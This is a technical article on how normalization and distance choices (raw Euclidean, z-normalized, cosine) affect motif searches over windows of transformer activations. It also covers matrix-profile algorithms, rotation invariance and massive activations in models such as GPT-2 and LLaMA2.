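# Normalization and distance choices for comparing windows of transformer activations

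## Activation windows and the search for similar ones

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the model uses the final ones to predict the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Each token has its own vector at every layer, so a passage of text produces a sequence of vectors, much like the parallel recordings from several monitors attached to a patient.

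People who study such recordings often look for stretches that recur, such as an unusually shaped heartbeat. The same search can run on activations, in the hope that the model does similar work on stretches of text with similar activations. Which stretches count as similar depends on the distance measure (usually raw Euclidean, z-normalized Euclidean or cosine) and on how the researcher centers and scales the activations beforehand. Two defensible choices can produce quite different matches from the same text.

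### One vector per token

GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) sets out. For each token the model looks up a learned vector, adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the sum to the first layer. A layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from the current token and the tokens before it, while the feed-forward part (also called the MLP) works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer ℓ the vector at token t is

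h(t, ℓ) = h(t, 0) + u(t, 1) + u(t, 2) + … + u(t, ℓ),

where h(t, 0) is the starting vector and u(t, k) is everything that layer k added at that token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. For anyone comparing activations this is awkward: a vector from layer 10 may still hold much of what layers 1 to 9 put there, and some trace of the original token too.

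The sum also tends to grow. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran one million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the vectors get longer with depth, with a wide spread between tokens. Models therefore rescale the vector before a layer reads it. In layer normalization (LayerNorm), the steps for one token's vector x with d entries are:

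1. Take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the d entries.
2. Replace each entry xᵢ by (xᵢ − μ)/σ.
3. Multiply each entry by a learned weight and add a learned constant.

After step 2, every vector has length √d. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), and the division then fixes the length of what remains. RMSNorm, the variant used in the Llama models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. This seems to make little difference, since Gupta and colleagues found that the vectors in all the models they studied have, on average, almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1).

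GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen all use pre-LN, in which each layer receives a rescaled copy of the residual stream. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) stresses that the stream itself is never normalized. BERT and its relatives use the older post-LN arrangement, which normalizes the stream after each addition. Before choosing a distance, a researcher recording a pre-LN model has to decide whether to save the stream or the rescaled copy. Because the lengths of the stream's vectors change with depth, a raw distance between windows from different layers mostly reflects which layers they came from.

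### Windows, neighbors and the matrix profile

Recording one layer's activations over a text of n tokens yields an array with n rows and d columns. An activation window is m consecutive rows of that array, and window i starts at token i. Each column is one dimension, and its values from token to token form an ordinary time series. With n = 1,000, m = 8 and d = 768, there are n − m + 1 = 993 windows, each containing m × d = 6,144 numbers.

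The search takes window i, computes its distance D(i, j) to the other windows j, and keeps the smallest. The window at that smallest distance is the nearest neighbor of i. Repeating this for every i gives a list of nearest-neighbor distances, the matrix profile, which Yeh (2018), in *Towards a Near Universal Time Series Data Mining Tool*, made the basis of a whole set of methods for time series:

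P(i) = the minimum of D(i, j) over all j with |i − j| ≥ m.

Low values in P mark motifs, or recurring patterns. The two windows in the closest pair always share the lowest value, since each is the other's nearest neighbor.

The condition |i − j| ≥ m keeps a window from matching a slightly shifted copy of itself. In a smooth recording, windows one step apart are nearly identical, and without an exclusion rule these trivial matches would fill the list. The width of the exclusion zone is a matter of convention. Yeh ignores m/2 positions on either side, whereas Mendoza-Cardenas, Silva and Brockmeier (2026), in *QSMP*, a method for finding representative waveforms, ignore only m/4. With m = 8, the m/2 rule still admits two windows five tokens apart, which share three tokens. Requiring a full m rules out every pair that shares a token and excludes few other pairs. Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues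 also bar windows that span a splice between two pieces of recording from being neighbors. A corpus of many short documents needs the same rule at every document boundary, because a window across a boundary joins the end of one text to the start of another.

Computing all the distances one by one is slow. Yeh gives the example of a boiler that reports its pressure once a minute for a year. Comparing every pair of week-long windows takes about 133 billion distance computations, which he estimates would take 153.8 days with a plain loop and 1.2 hours with his algorithm. The algorithm saves time by exploiting the overlap between successive windows under one particular distance, the z-normalized Euclidean distance. His definition of a motif also uses that distance, as does the current formulation by Ranade (2026) in *PANACHE*, an algorithm that searches many window lengths in one pass. Anyone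 who runs a program based on these definitions on activations is therefore choosing z-normalization, perhaps without noticing.

Time-series research also shows that including too many dimensions can hide a repeated pattern. Yeh writes that a motif search over all dimensions at once is "generally guaranteed to fail". Yeh, Kavantzas and Keogh illustrate this in *Matrix Profile VI* with motion capture of a boxer who throws the same punch twice. His dominant hand moves almost identically each time, but differences in the movement of his feet and other hand outweigh the similarity. In a synthetic example in Yeh's thesis, two dimensions contain a repeated pattern of length 30 and all the others are random walks. The distance of the best match rises steeply once the search must include a third dimension.

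It is unclear how far this carries over to a residual stream with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A marker on a boxer's foot is irrelevant to the punch and easy to leave out, but irrelevant information in a residual stream may be spread across many columns. This is because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, the stream has no privileged basis, so rotating all its vectors and the weights that act on them would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that most of the 4,096 individual dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B keep strongly correlated values from one layer to the next. But a running sum would show much the same correlation along almost any direction, so the finding is little evidence that individual columns are special.

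### Three places to normalize

Each normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but they differ in which values they use to compute them. Within-window z-normalization uses the m values of each dimension in the window. Token-wise normalization uses the d values of each token, as in step 2 of LayerNorm. Corpus standardization uses the values of each dimension over a large sample of tokens, so the same d means and d standard deviations apply to every window. Whitening also uses the whole corpus, but it normalizes along directions (weighted combinations of dimensions) and also removes the correlations between dimensions.

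Gupta and colleagues draw part of this distinction by contrasting LayerNorm, which computes two statistics for each vector, with batch normalization, which uses the same 2d statistics for all vectors. The following made-up window has three tokens and three dimensions, A, B and C. Over the corpus, the dimensions have means 0, 20 and 1 and standard deviations 2, 10 and 1.

| Token | Recorded values (A, B, C) | Within the window, per dimension | Within each token | Over the corpus, per dimension |
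|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 10, 4 | −1.22, −1.22, 1.41 | −1.07, 1.34, −0.27 | 0.5, −1, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 20, 1 | 0, 0, −0.71 | −0.65, 1.41, −0.76 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 30, 1 | 1.22, 1.22, −0.71 | −0.63, 1.41, −0.78 | 1.5, 1, 0 |

Normalizing each dimension within the window makes A and B identical, because both rise in even steps and the operation removes level and size. Normalizing within each token keeps B as the largest entry at every token, and makes tokens 2 and 3 almost the same even though the third vector is about 50% longer than the second. Corpus standardization preserves the level of each dimension relative to its usual value, so C is three standard deviations above its mean at the first token and at its mean afterwards.

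These differences determine which windows match. Suppose a second window is the same except that B has the values 110, 120, 130. Within-window normalization puts the two windows at distance zero, but after corpus standardization they are ten units apart in B at every token. If the second window instead differs only in that the vector of token 3 is twice as long, token-wise normalization makes the two windows identical, while the other two operations leave them different.

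The operations also differ in how much they depend on the columns. Dividing a vector by its length gives the same distances before and after a rotation of the stream. Dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation does not, so both per-dimension methods assume that the model's coordinates are sensible units of comparison. (This follows from the definitions; it is not an experimental finding.)

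### What a match can indicate

The search can be informative because layers communicate only through the stream. If two tokens bring the same vector to a feed-forward part, it adds the same update to both. The guarantee is weaker for attention, which also draws on earlier tokens that may lie outside the window. A close match is therefore fair evidence that the model is in a similar state at both places and will go on in a partly similar way. It is weaker evidence that the same steps led there, since the stream is a sum and different updates can add up to nearly the same total. A researcher interested in the steps could search the updates u(t, ℓ) instead. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) isolates layer contributions this way, by subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it, though for a different purpose.

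Closeness between activations can reflect meaningful properties of the text. *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts an early experiment in which a researcher clustered the activations of a word-prediction network. Nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although nobody had given the network these categories. Inputs that led to similar predictions lay close together. However, that experiment compared single vectors, and windows can match for less informative reasons.

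The simplest reason for two windows of activations to be similar is that they contain the same words. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* studies one continuation placed after two different prompts, in models that add no position vector to the residual stream. Before the first layer, the two copies of the continuation have identical vectors, so a search there would report a perfect match even though no layer has run yet. Later layers add information from the context, but the starting vector remains part of the sum in the residual stream.

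Position can also produce matches. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream at the start, so windows at token 50 of two documents share a component unrelated to their content. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that in GPT-J, position enters only inside attention and is never added directly to the stream. Activations can still depend on position without that direct addition. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that, in two language models, the correlation between a token's vector and earlier ones changes with the token's place in the sequence. The vectors also varied in more independent directions as the text went on.

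Lubana and colleagues also found that up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector lay in the space spanned by the 500 vectors before it. Any 500 vectors would capture some of that variance because they span many dimensions, but the activations also had far more structure over time than an artificial sequence with stationary statistics. Two windows from one document may therefore be close simply because they share a topic or style, and excluding overlapping windows does not prevent this. *The residual stream has a geometry of time*, an exploratory LessWrong post, reports that such slow-changing information is concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace, which one could then project out. Its author presents this as an early result, posted to collect objections.

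Lastly, sink tokens, usually the first token or an early delimiter, draw much of the attention regardless of their content. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, encountered this effect when they trained a network to reconstruct attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. A few tokens held most of the weight, and the network reconstructed the main patterns only after logarithmic rescaling. In the residual stream, sink tokens often carry massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions. Two windows that each contain a sink token can match because of these values alone.

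### The missing comparison

Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that compares raw Euclidean, z-normalized and cosine distances for finding motifs in transformer activations. Several works come close. Katzy and colleagues mine recurring patterns at scale, but in attention maps. Fernando and Guitchounts treat the residual stream as a system that evolves over time, but they use depth as time and follow the last token of each text through the layers. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) likewise applies wavelets, a standard time-series tool, to one token's path through the layers. Lubana and colleagues follow activations from token to token, but they decompose each vector into a predictable and a novel part and do not search for similar windows.

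The available evidence is indirect. Time-series research has tested distances and normalizations on windows, but mostly windows of sensor data, which has far fewer dimensions than a residual stream and changes more smoothly. Language model research has tested them on activations and text embeddings, but mostly on single vectors, where within-window normalization doesn't apply.

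## What raw Euclidean, z-normalized and cosine distances measure

In one dimension, a window is a list of m numbers, which makes the differences between the three distances easy to see. The algebra in this section follows from the definitions, and the numerical examples are made up, so neither is evidence about how real activations behave.

### One dimension

Let x = (x₁, …, xₘ) and y = (y₁, …, yₘ) be the values of one dimension in two windows. Write μ(x) for the mean of x, σ(x) for its standard deviation (dividing by m) and ‖x‖ for its length, the root of the sum of its squares. With every sum running over the m tokens, the definitions are:

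- Raw Euclidean distance: D(x, y)² = Σ (xₜ − yₜ)²
- z-normalized distance: Z(x, y)² = Σ ((xₜ − μ(x))/σ(x) − (yₜ − μ(y))/σ(y))²
- Cosine similarity: cos(x, y) = Σ xₜyₜ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine is largest for the best match, so a search either maximizes it or minimizes 1 − cos.

Schäfer, Brand and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Exact Similarity Search*, adopt the z-normalized distance "like all prior works", and *Discovering Leitmotifs in Multidimensional Time Series* (2024) calls it the prevalent measure for motif discovery. It is the Pearson correlation r in another form, as three steps show:

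1. Call the normalized windows u and v. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, so Σuₜ² = Σvₜ² = m.
2. The Pearson correlation is the average product of normalized values, so Σuₜvₜ = mr.
3. Expanding the square gives Z² = Σuₜ² + Σvₜ² − 2Σuₜvₜ = m + m − 2mr = 2m(1 − r).

The distance is therefore 0 for perfectly correlated windows, √(2m) for uncorrelated ones and 2√m for perfectly anticorrelated ones. With m = 8, these are 0, 4 and 5.66. For a given correlation, the distance grows with √m, so a distance of 2 means a closer match in a long window than in a short one. Some software divides by m − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which changes the squared distance to 2(m − 1)(1 − r) but does not change the ranking.

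The same expansion works for cosine. If x and y both have Euclidean norm 1, then D² = 1 + 1 − 2cos = 2(1 − cos), so ranking by cosine is the same as dividing every window by its norm and ranking by Euclidean distance. The correlation r is the cosine between the two windows after subtracting each window's mean.

Raw distance contains everything that the other two discard. Its square splits exactly into three parts:

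D² = m(μ(x) − μ(y))² + m(σ(x) − σ(y))² + 2mσ(x)σ(y)(1 − r).

The squared Euclidean distance between two windows splits into three parts, which measure their differences in level, fluctuation size and shape. A z-normalized search keeps only the 1 − r in the shape part, where r is the correlation between the windows. The matching split for cosine is D² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos), where the first part measures the difference in vector length.

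### Three different winners

Suppose the query is (10, 11, 12, 11) and the text offers three candidate windows. Each distance prefers a different one (best values in bold):

| Candidate | Values | Raw distance | z-normalized distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 10, 12, 11 | **1.41** | 2 | 0.998 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 20 | **0** | 0.852 |
| C | 20, 22, 24, 23 | 22.6 | 0.59 | **0.9998** |

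Candidate A is the query with its first two values swapped. The swap changes two values by 1 each, so the raw distance is only √2, but it also lowers the correlation to 0.5, so Z² = 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4.

Candidate B is the query with 10 subtracted from every value, so the two have the same shape and are identical after z-normalization. Their raw Euclidean distance is √(4 × 10²) = 20 because the values differ by 10 at each of the four tokens.

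Candidate C is twice the query, except that its last value is 23 instead of 22. The doubling doesn't affect cosine distance. Raw distance puts C last, and nearly all of the distance comes from the difference in means, which accounts for 506.25 of the squared distance of 509. The difference in fluctuation size accounts for 2.38 and the difference in shape for 0.37.

The cosines of A and C are almost equal, although the windows look quite different. All the values lie far from zero compared with how much they vary, so the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Cosine depends on where zero is. Subtracting 11 from every value in the query and the candidates leaves the raw and z-normalized distances unchanged, but the cosines become 0.5 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.12 for C, which makes A the closest match by cosine. Anyone who reports a cosine search therefore has to say whether they centered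 the activations first and on what mean.

Each of the three distances can be appropriate, depending on what the dimension's level means. If a high value carries information, such as that the text is in French, B is a poor match because it lacks that information. B may be the match the researcher wants if the level drifts for reasons unrelated to the computation of interest.

### From one dimension to a whole window

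An activation window X has m tokens and d dimensions. Let xₜ be its vector at token t and yₜ the corresponding vector in a second window Y. Raw Euclidean distance extends to windows without any further choice. It is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all m × d entries, and the total is the same whether they are added token by token or dimension by dimension. Cosine and z-normalization do require a choice, and at least three versions are easy to implement in a search program.

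**Cosine of the flattened window.** Lay the m vectors end to end as one vector with m × d entries, and take the cosine between the two long vectors. Writing ‖X‖ for the length of the long vector, the result is

cos(X, Y) = Σ xₜ·yₜ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) = Σ wₜ cos(xₜ, yₜ), where wₜ = ‖xₜ‖ ‖yₜ‖ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

This is a weighted sum of the cosines at each token, and tokens with long vectors get most of the weight.

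**Mean of the token cosines.** Compute the cosine at each token and average the m results. Every token now counts equally, whatever its length.

Flattened cosine and mean token cosine can rank the same candidates in opposite orders, as an example with two tokens and two dimensions shows. Let the query's vectors be (10, 0) and (1, 0). Candidate E has (10, 0) and (−1, 0), so its first token matches exactly and its second points in the opposite direction. Candidate F has (8, 6) and (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8 at both tokens. The flattened cosine is 0.98 for E and 0.8 for F, because the first token supplies 99% of the weight. The mean token cosine is 0 for E and 0.8 for F. A single token with an unusually long vector can therefore determine which candidate matches best under flattened cosine.

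There is a convenient way to get the mean token cosine from a program that only knows Euclidean distance. Divide each token's vector by its length, then compute the raw distance between the windows. By the unit-vector identity, each token contributes 2(1 − cos(xₜ, yₜ)) to the squared distance, so the total is

D² = 2m(1 − mean token cosine).

Ranking windows from smallest to largest distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them from largest to smallest mean cosine. Since this scaling gives every token length 1, all the weights are 1/m and the flattened cosine also equals the mean token cosine.

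**Z-normalized distances summed over dimensions** normalize each column of X and Y separately. The distance for dimension k depends only on rₖ, the correlation between its m values in X and its m values in Y. Adding the squared distances over all d dimensions gives 2md(1 − mean of the rₖ), which ranks pairs of windows by average correlation. Every dimension has the same weight, even if it is flat or noisy.

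The usual multidimensional definitions add up the distances without squaring them first, and this can change which candidate is closest. For example, with m = 4 and two dimensions, a candidate that correlates with the query at 1 and 0.5 has distances of 0 and 2, while one that correlates at 0.82 in both dimensions has distances of 1.2 and 1.2. The first is closer by plain sum (2 against 2.4), but the second is closer by sum of squares (2.88 against 4). Compared with sums of squares, plain sums favor candidates that match perfectly in some dimensions and poorly in others.

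Many motif algorithms go further and drop the worst-matching dimensions altogether. Yeh's k-dimensional distance uses only the k dimensions in which the two windows match best, and *MOMENTI* (2025), an algorithm for motif search in multidimensional series, likewise picks the subset of dimensions with the smallest sum of distances. The subset can differ from one pair of windows to the next. This removes irrelevant dimensions such as the boxer's feet, but not irrelevant information spread across many dimensions.

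One can also z-normalize along the wrong axis by accident. Flattening a window and z-normalizing the resulting list subtracts one mean from all m × d entries, so the dimensions keep their separate levels. The comparison then measures the correlation between the flattened windows. Gupta and colleagues found that the entries of a residual-stream vector average out to almost zero, so this correlation should be very close to the flattened cosine, and a search labeled as z-normalized would in effect be a cosine search. Schäfer and colleagues note that the values of a time series have an order, whereas the entries of an embedding could be shuffled without loss. An activation window has an order along its tokens but none along its dimensions.

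### What each version ignores

All of these are Euclidean distances between windows prepared in different ways (for the z-normalized distance, this assumes summed squares). The preparation determines which changes to the windows don't affect the distance. In the table below, the first three kinds of change apply to only one of the two windows, while the rotation applies to the whole space and therefore to both.

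| Version | Preparation | Same vector added to every token | Whole window multiplied by a positive number | Tokens rescaled one by one | Space rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Euclidean | None | Distance changes | Distance changes | Distance changes | No effect |
| Flattened cosine | Divide the window by its length | Distance changes | No effect | Distance changes | No effect |
| Mean token cosine | Divide each token's vector by its length | Distance changes | No effect | No effect | No effect |
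| z-normalized by dimension | Normalize each dimension over the window | No effect | No effect | Distance changes | Distance changes |
| Centered flattened cosine | Subtract the window's mean vector, then divide by its length | No effect | No effect | Distance changes | No effect |

The distance in the last row subtracts each dimension's mean, as z-normalization does, but then divides the whole window by a single number instead of scaling each dimension separately. Applying the same rotation to both windows therefore doesn't change the distance. However, dimensions with large fluctuations still influence it more than the others, which z-normalization would prevent.

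Whether a distance should ignore a kind of variation depends on where that variation comes from. Ignoring the length of token vectors makes sense if length carries little information about the computation, which has to be tested by experiments on the vectors. The rotation column is harder to interpret because activations don't get rotated by accident, so the property may look like a technicality.

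### Why rotation matters

In this example, each window has four tokens and two dimensions. The query is (−10, 10, −10, 10) in the first dimension and (−1, −1, 1, 1) in the second. Candidate G matches the query in the first dimension and has the opposite sign in the second. Candidate H matches the query in the second dimension but is (0, 0, −10, 10) in the first, where its correlation with the query is 0.71.

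| Distance to the query | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, original axes | 4 | 14.1 |
| Raw, axes rotated by 45° | 4 | 14.1 |
| z-normalized, original axes | 4 | 1.53 |
| z-normalized, axes rotated by 45° | 0.56 | 2.15 |

The z-normalized figures are square roots of summed squares. In the original axes, z-normalization gives the small second dimension the same weight as the large first one, so the sign flip in G makes H the closer match. The rotation mixes both signals into both columns without changing the geometry of the windows. The small signal then makes up about 1% of the query's variance in each column, so the flip has little effect and G is the closer match.

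Recall that this kind of rotation can leave a transformer's behavior unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, relies on a result by Ashkboos and colleagues about models that use RMSNorm. Rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged, so rotating before or after the normalization gives the same result:

RMSNorm(X) = RMSNorm(XQᵀ)Q, for any rotation Q.

The learned weights that normally follow the division would break this property, so *QuaRot* first moves them into the neighboring weight matrices. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, adds that the same rotation has to apply everywhere the model reads from or writes to the residual stream, from the token embeddings to the output. LayerNorm needs one more adjustment because it removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation changes that direction.

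The original and rotated models produce the same outputs for every text but have different numbers in their residual streams. Raw and cosine searches find the same motifs in both models. A z-normalized search may find different motifs, but these differences cannot reflect any difference in the models' behavior. A researcher might encounter this problem when recording activations from a model that someone has already rotated for compression.

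The objection does not apply if training happens to align meaningful features with the dimensions, and there is some evidence that it does. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reported that in practice the coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each dimension.

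de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured the strength of the effect in 12 language models. For each dimension of one model, they found the best-correlated dimension of another on a training set of sentences, then checked the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no difference. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones, and the original axes came out ahead in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find did far better than either.

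The dimensions are therefore slightly special. Their advantage is very consistent, but 0.02 is weak support for treating each dimension as a natural unit, and the large gap to the best rotation suggests that most of the relevant structure lies along other directions. The study averaged over whole sentences, so it doesn't show how often z-normalized window matches would remain after a rotation. A researcher can test this by randomly rotating their own activations and repeating the search.

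Oskin (2026) found similar evidence in smaller models trained from scratch. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, he trained 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 Small that differed only in random seed. After he aligned two of them by their output directions, the frames in which they represented concepts were still about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be. He also inserted 13 different fixed rotations across 25 training runs and got the same quality each time. The task apparently doesn't determine the axes, at least at this size and as far as his benchmarks could detect.

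De Varda and colleagues point out, however, that Euclidean comparisons ignore whatever the axes do encode, which is a drawback of being unaffected by rotation. This drawback matters more for neurons inside the feed-forward layers, where the model fixes the axes by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Normalizing each dimension is therefore better justified for windows of neuron activations than for windows of the residual stream.

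Raw Euclidean distance is unchanged by rotation, but it treats a difference of a given size as equally important in every direction. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, tested a similar assumption while deleting directions from the residual stream to make models smaller. In Llama 3.2 3B, disturbances of the same size affected the model's predictions differently depending on their direction. Deleting 30% of the directions with a rule that accounted for this sensitivity gave a perplexity of 30 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better), compared with 57 for a rule that used only the size of the activations. The model may therefore treat one window much more like the query than another at the same raw distance. One could weight directions by sensitivity when computing the distance, but this is only a suggestion, since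 the study concerns pruning.

### Which versions are true metrics

A metric is a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical objects, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from x to y is never greater than the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to y. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) explains that if a search program knows the distances from z to x and from z to y, it can use the inequality to bound the distance between x and y. The program can then skip many comparisons.

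Raw Euclidean distance is a metric, but 1 − cos violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, 1 − cos is 1 between the first and last, while the two 45° steps add up to only 0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) gives two metric alternatives, the angle itself and √(2 − 2cos). *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) proves that for correlation r, √(2(1 − r)) satisfies the triangle inequality but 1 − r does not.

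The z-normalized distance is √m times that square root, so it obeys the inequality too. But Akbarinia and Cloez (2019), in *Efficient Matrix Profile Computation Using Different Distance Functions*, correctly remark that it fails the axioms of a distance, because different windows can be at distance zero, as the shifted candidate B showed. Cosine distances have the same defect, since different parallel vectors are also at distance zero. This defect doesn't prevent a program from using the inequality to skip comparisons.

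Choosing the best k dimensions for each pair of windows breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose k = 1, window X matches Y perfectly in the first dimension, and Y matches Z perfectly in the second. Both distances are zero, but X and Z may not match in any dimension. Grouping motifs into families by following chains of close matches can therefore put windows that have nothing in common in the same family.

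The window with the smallest 1 − cos also has the smallest √(2 − 2cos), so both forms find the same nearest neighbor. The choice between them matters when a program prunes its search, averages distances or applies a threshold.

### What the fast algorithms support

Fast matrix-profile programs reuse calculations from overlapping windows. In one dimension, the sum of products between windows i and j is the sum between windows i − 1 and j − 1, minus the product that drops out and plus the one that enters. Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues combine this update with running means and standard deviations, so each new z-normalized distance takes a fixed number of operations regardless of window length.

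Nothing about the trick is specific to z-normalization. Akbarinia and Cloez give the corresponding update for raw distance,

D(i, j)² = D(i − 1, j − 1)² − (xᵢ₋₁ − xⱼ₋₁)² + (xᵢ₊ₘ₋₁ − xⱼ₊ₘ₋₁)²,

where the subscripts now count tokens from the start of the text. In their tests this ran several times faster than SCRIMP++, a leading z-normalized algorithm. They wanted it because z-normalization had hidden an anomaly in one of their series and breaks down on stretches of constant values.

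The same idea extends to whole activation windows (this is a derivation, and no published benchmark on activations supports it). Let g(i, j) be any quantity that compares the vectors of two single tokens, i and j, and let S(i, j) be its sum over the m aligned token pairs of windows i and j. Then

S(i, j) = S(i − 1, j − 1) − g(i − 1, j − 1) + g(i + m − 1, j + m − 1).

If g is the squared distance between the two vectors, S is the squared raw distance. If g is their cosine, S is m times the mean token cosine. If g is their dot product, S is the numerator of the flattened cosine, and the denominator comes from running sums of squared lengths. In each case, one matrix multiplication compares all pairs of tokens, and the remaining addition along diagonals takes little compute. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the full table has 10 billion entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, so a program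 has to process it in blocks. Very large activations also leave rounding errors in a running sum after they are subtracted, which is a reason to keep the sums in double precision.

Per-dimension z-normalization needs a separate running sum for every dimension, rather than one such table, because each dimension has its own standard deviation in each window. With 1,000 tokens, windows of 8 tokens and 768 dimensions, there are about 490,000 pairs of windows and 380 million updates. That is still quick, but selecting the best k dimensions requires sorting 768 distances for every pair.

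Existing software supports only some of these comparisons. STUMPY, an open-source Python library for matrix profiles, z-normalizes by default. Setting `normalize` to false switches to non-normalized distances, and the parameter p then selects Euclidean distance (p = 2) or Manhattan distance (p = 1). Manhattan distance is the sum of absolute differences and, unlike Euclidean distance, changes under rotation. STUMPY's main matrix-profile functions have no cosine option. Its multidimensional function compares a recording only with itself, so it cannot search one text for windows that resemble those in another.

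Scaling every token to unit length and running the non-normalized search can give the wrong ranking when there are many dimensions. In the z-normalized case, the STUMPY source code computes one distance per dimension, sorts them, and averages the k smallest without squaring. The library describes its non-normalized mode as the equivalent of the normalized one, so it probably averages the same way. But an average of per-dimension distances is not the Euclidean distance between windows, even with all d dimensions included. It changes under rotation and may not rank windows by their mean token cosine. Computing the table of token comparisons and adding along its diagonals is a better way to run a raw or cosine search over whole activation windows.

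## Massive activations: finding them and keeping them out of the match

Raw Euclidean distance and flattened cosine both add up all the entries of a window, so one enormous entry can outweigh everything else. Most large language models produce such entries. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call them massive activations and loosely define them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median for their layer. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values that a short text produces at one layer. The largest was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

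### Where they sit

Massive activations appear in the same few dimensions whatever the text. The tokens that carry them differ more between models, as three examples from that paper show:

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
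| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

GPT-2, like LLaMA2-13B, has massive activations only at the first token. In LLaMA2-70B they reach values above 15,000. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Gemma 3 they exceed 65,504, the largest number float16 can store. A float16 recording of Gemma 3's activations can therefore contain infinities, which make any distance computed from them meaningless.

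Massive activations usually appear abruptly in an early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the model and vanish near the end. In LLaMA2-7B they last from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Qwen3 8B, for instance, the feed-forward part of layer 7 creates them, and those of layers 35 and 36 remove them. A search over activations from a middle layer will almost certainly include them, but a search over the first layer won't.

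A massive activation is a single large value at one token, while an outlier dimension has large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them was a dimension with massive activations, so dealing with one problem does not fix the other.

Which dimensions hold massive activations depends on the individual trained model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of the small model Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. No two versions shared any of the three dimensions with the largest activations. Within one trained model, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. A researcher can therefore reuse a list of dimensions for new texts, but not for a retrained model of the same design.

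### How they arise

The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to draw on, so it can attend only to itself. Attention then does the same thing to it in every text: it multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace massive activations back to this isolation, in four steps:

1. In the early layers, the fixed matrix turns the first token's vector toward a particular direction s, almost regardless of which token it is.
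2. The feed-forward part of one early layer responds very strongly to s. Llama-style models compute two sets of weighted sums of the input, pass one set through a nonlinear function and multiply the two sets together, so the output can grow with the square of the input. In a few dimensions k, the output is roughly λₖ(s·h)², where h is the normalized input and λₖ is a very large constant.
3. The layer adds this output to the residual stream. Later layers add 100 to 1,000 times less in those dimensions, so the values barely change.
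4. One or a few layers near the end add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them.

All the affected dimensions respond to the same direction s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. The four largest values in LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They fit this account if the larger two belong to one token and the smaller two to another, because the ratios within the two pairs are 1.69 and 1.68.

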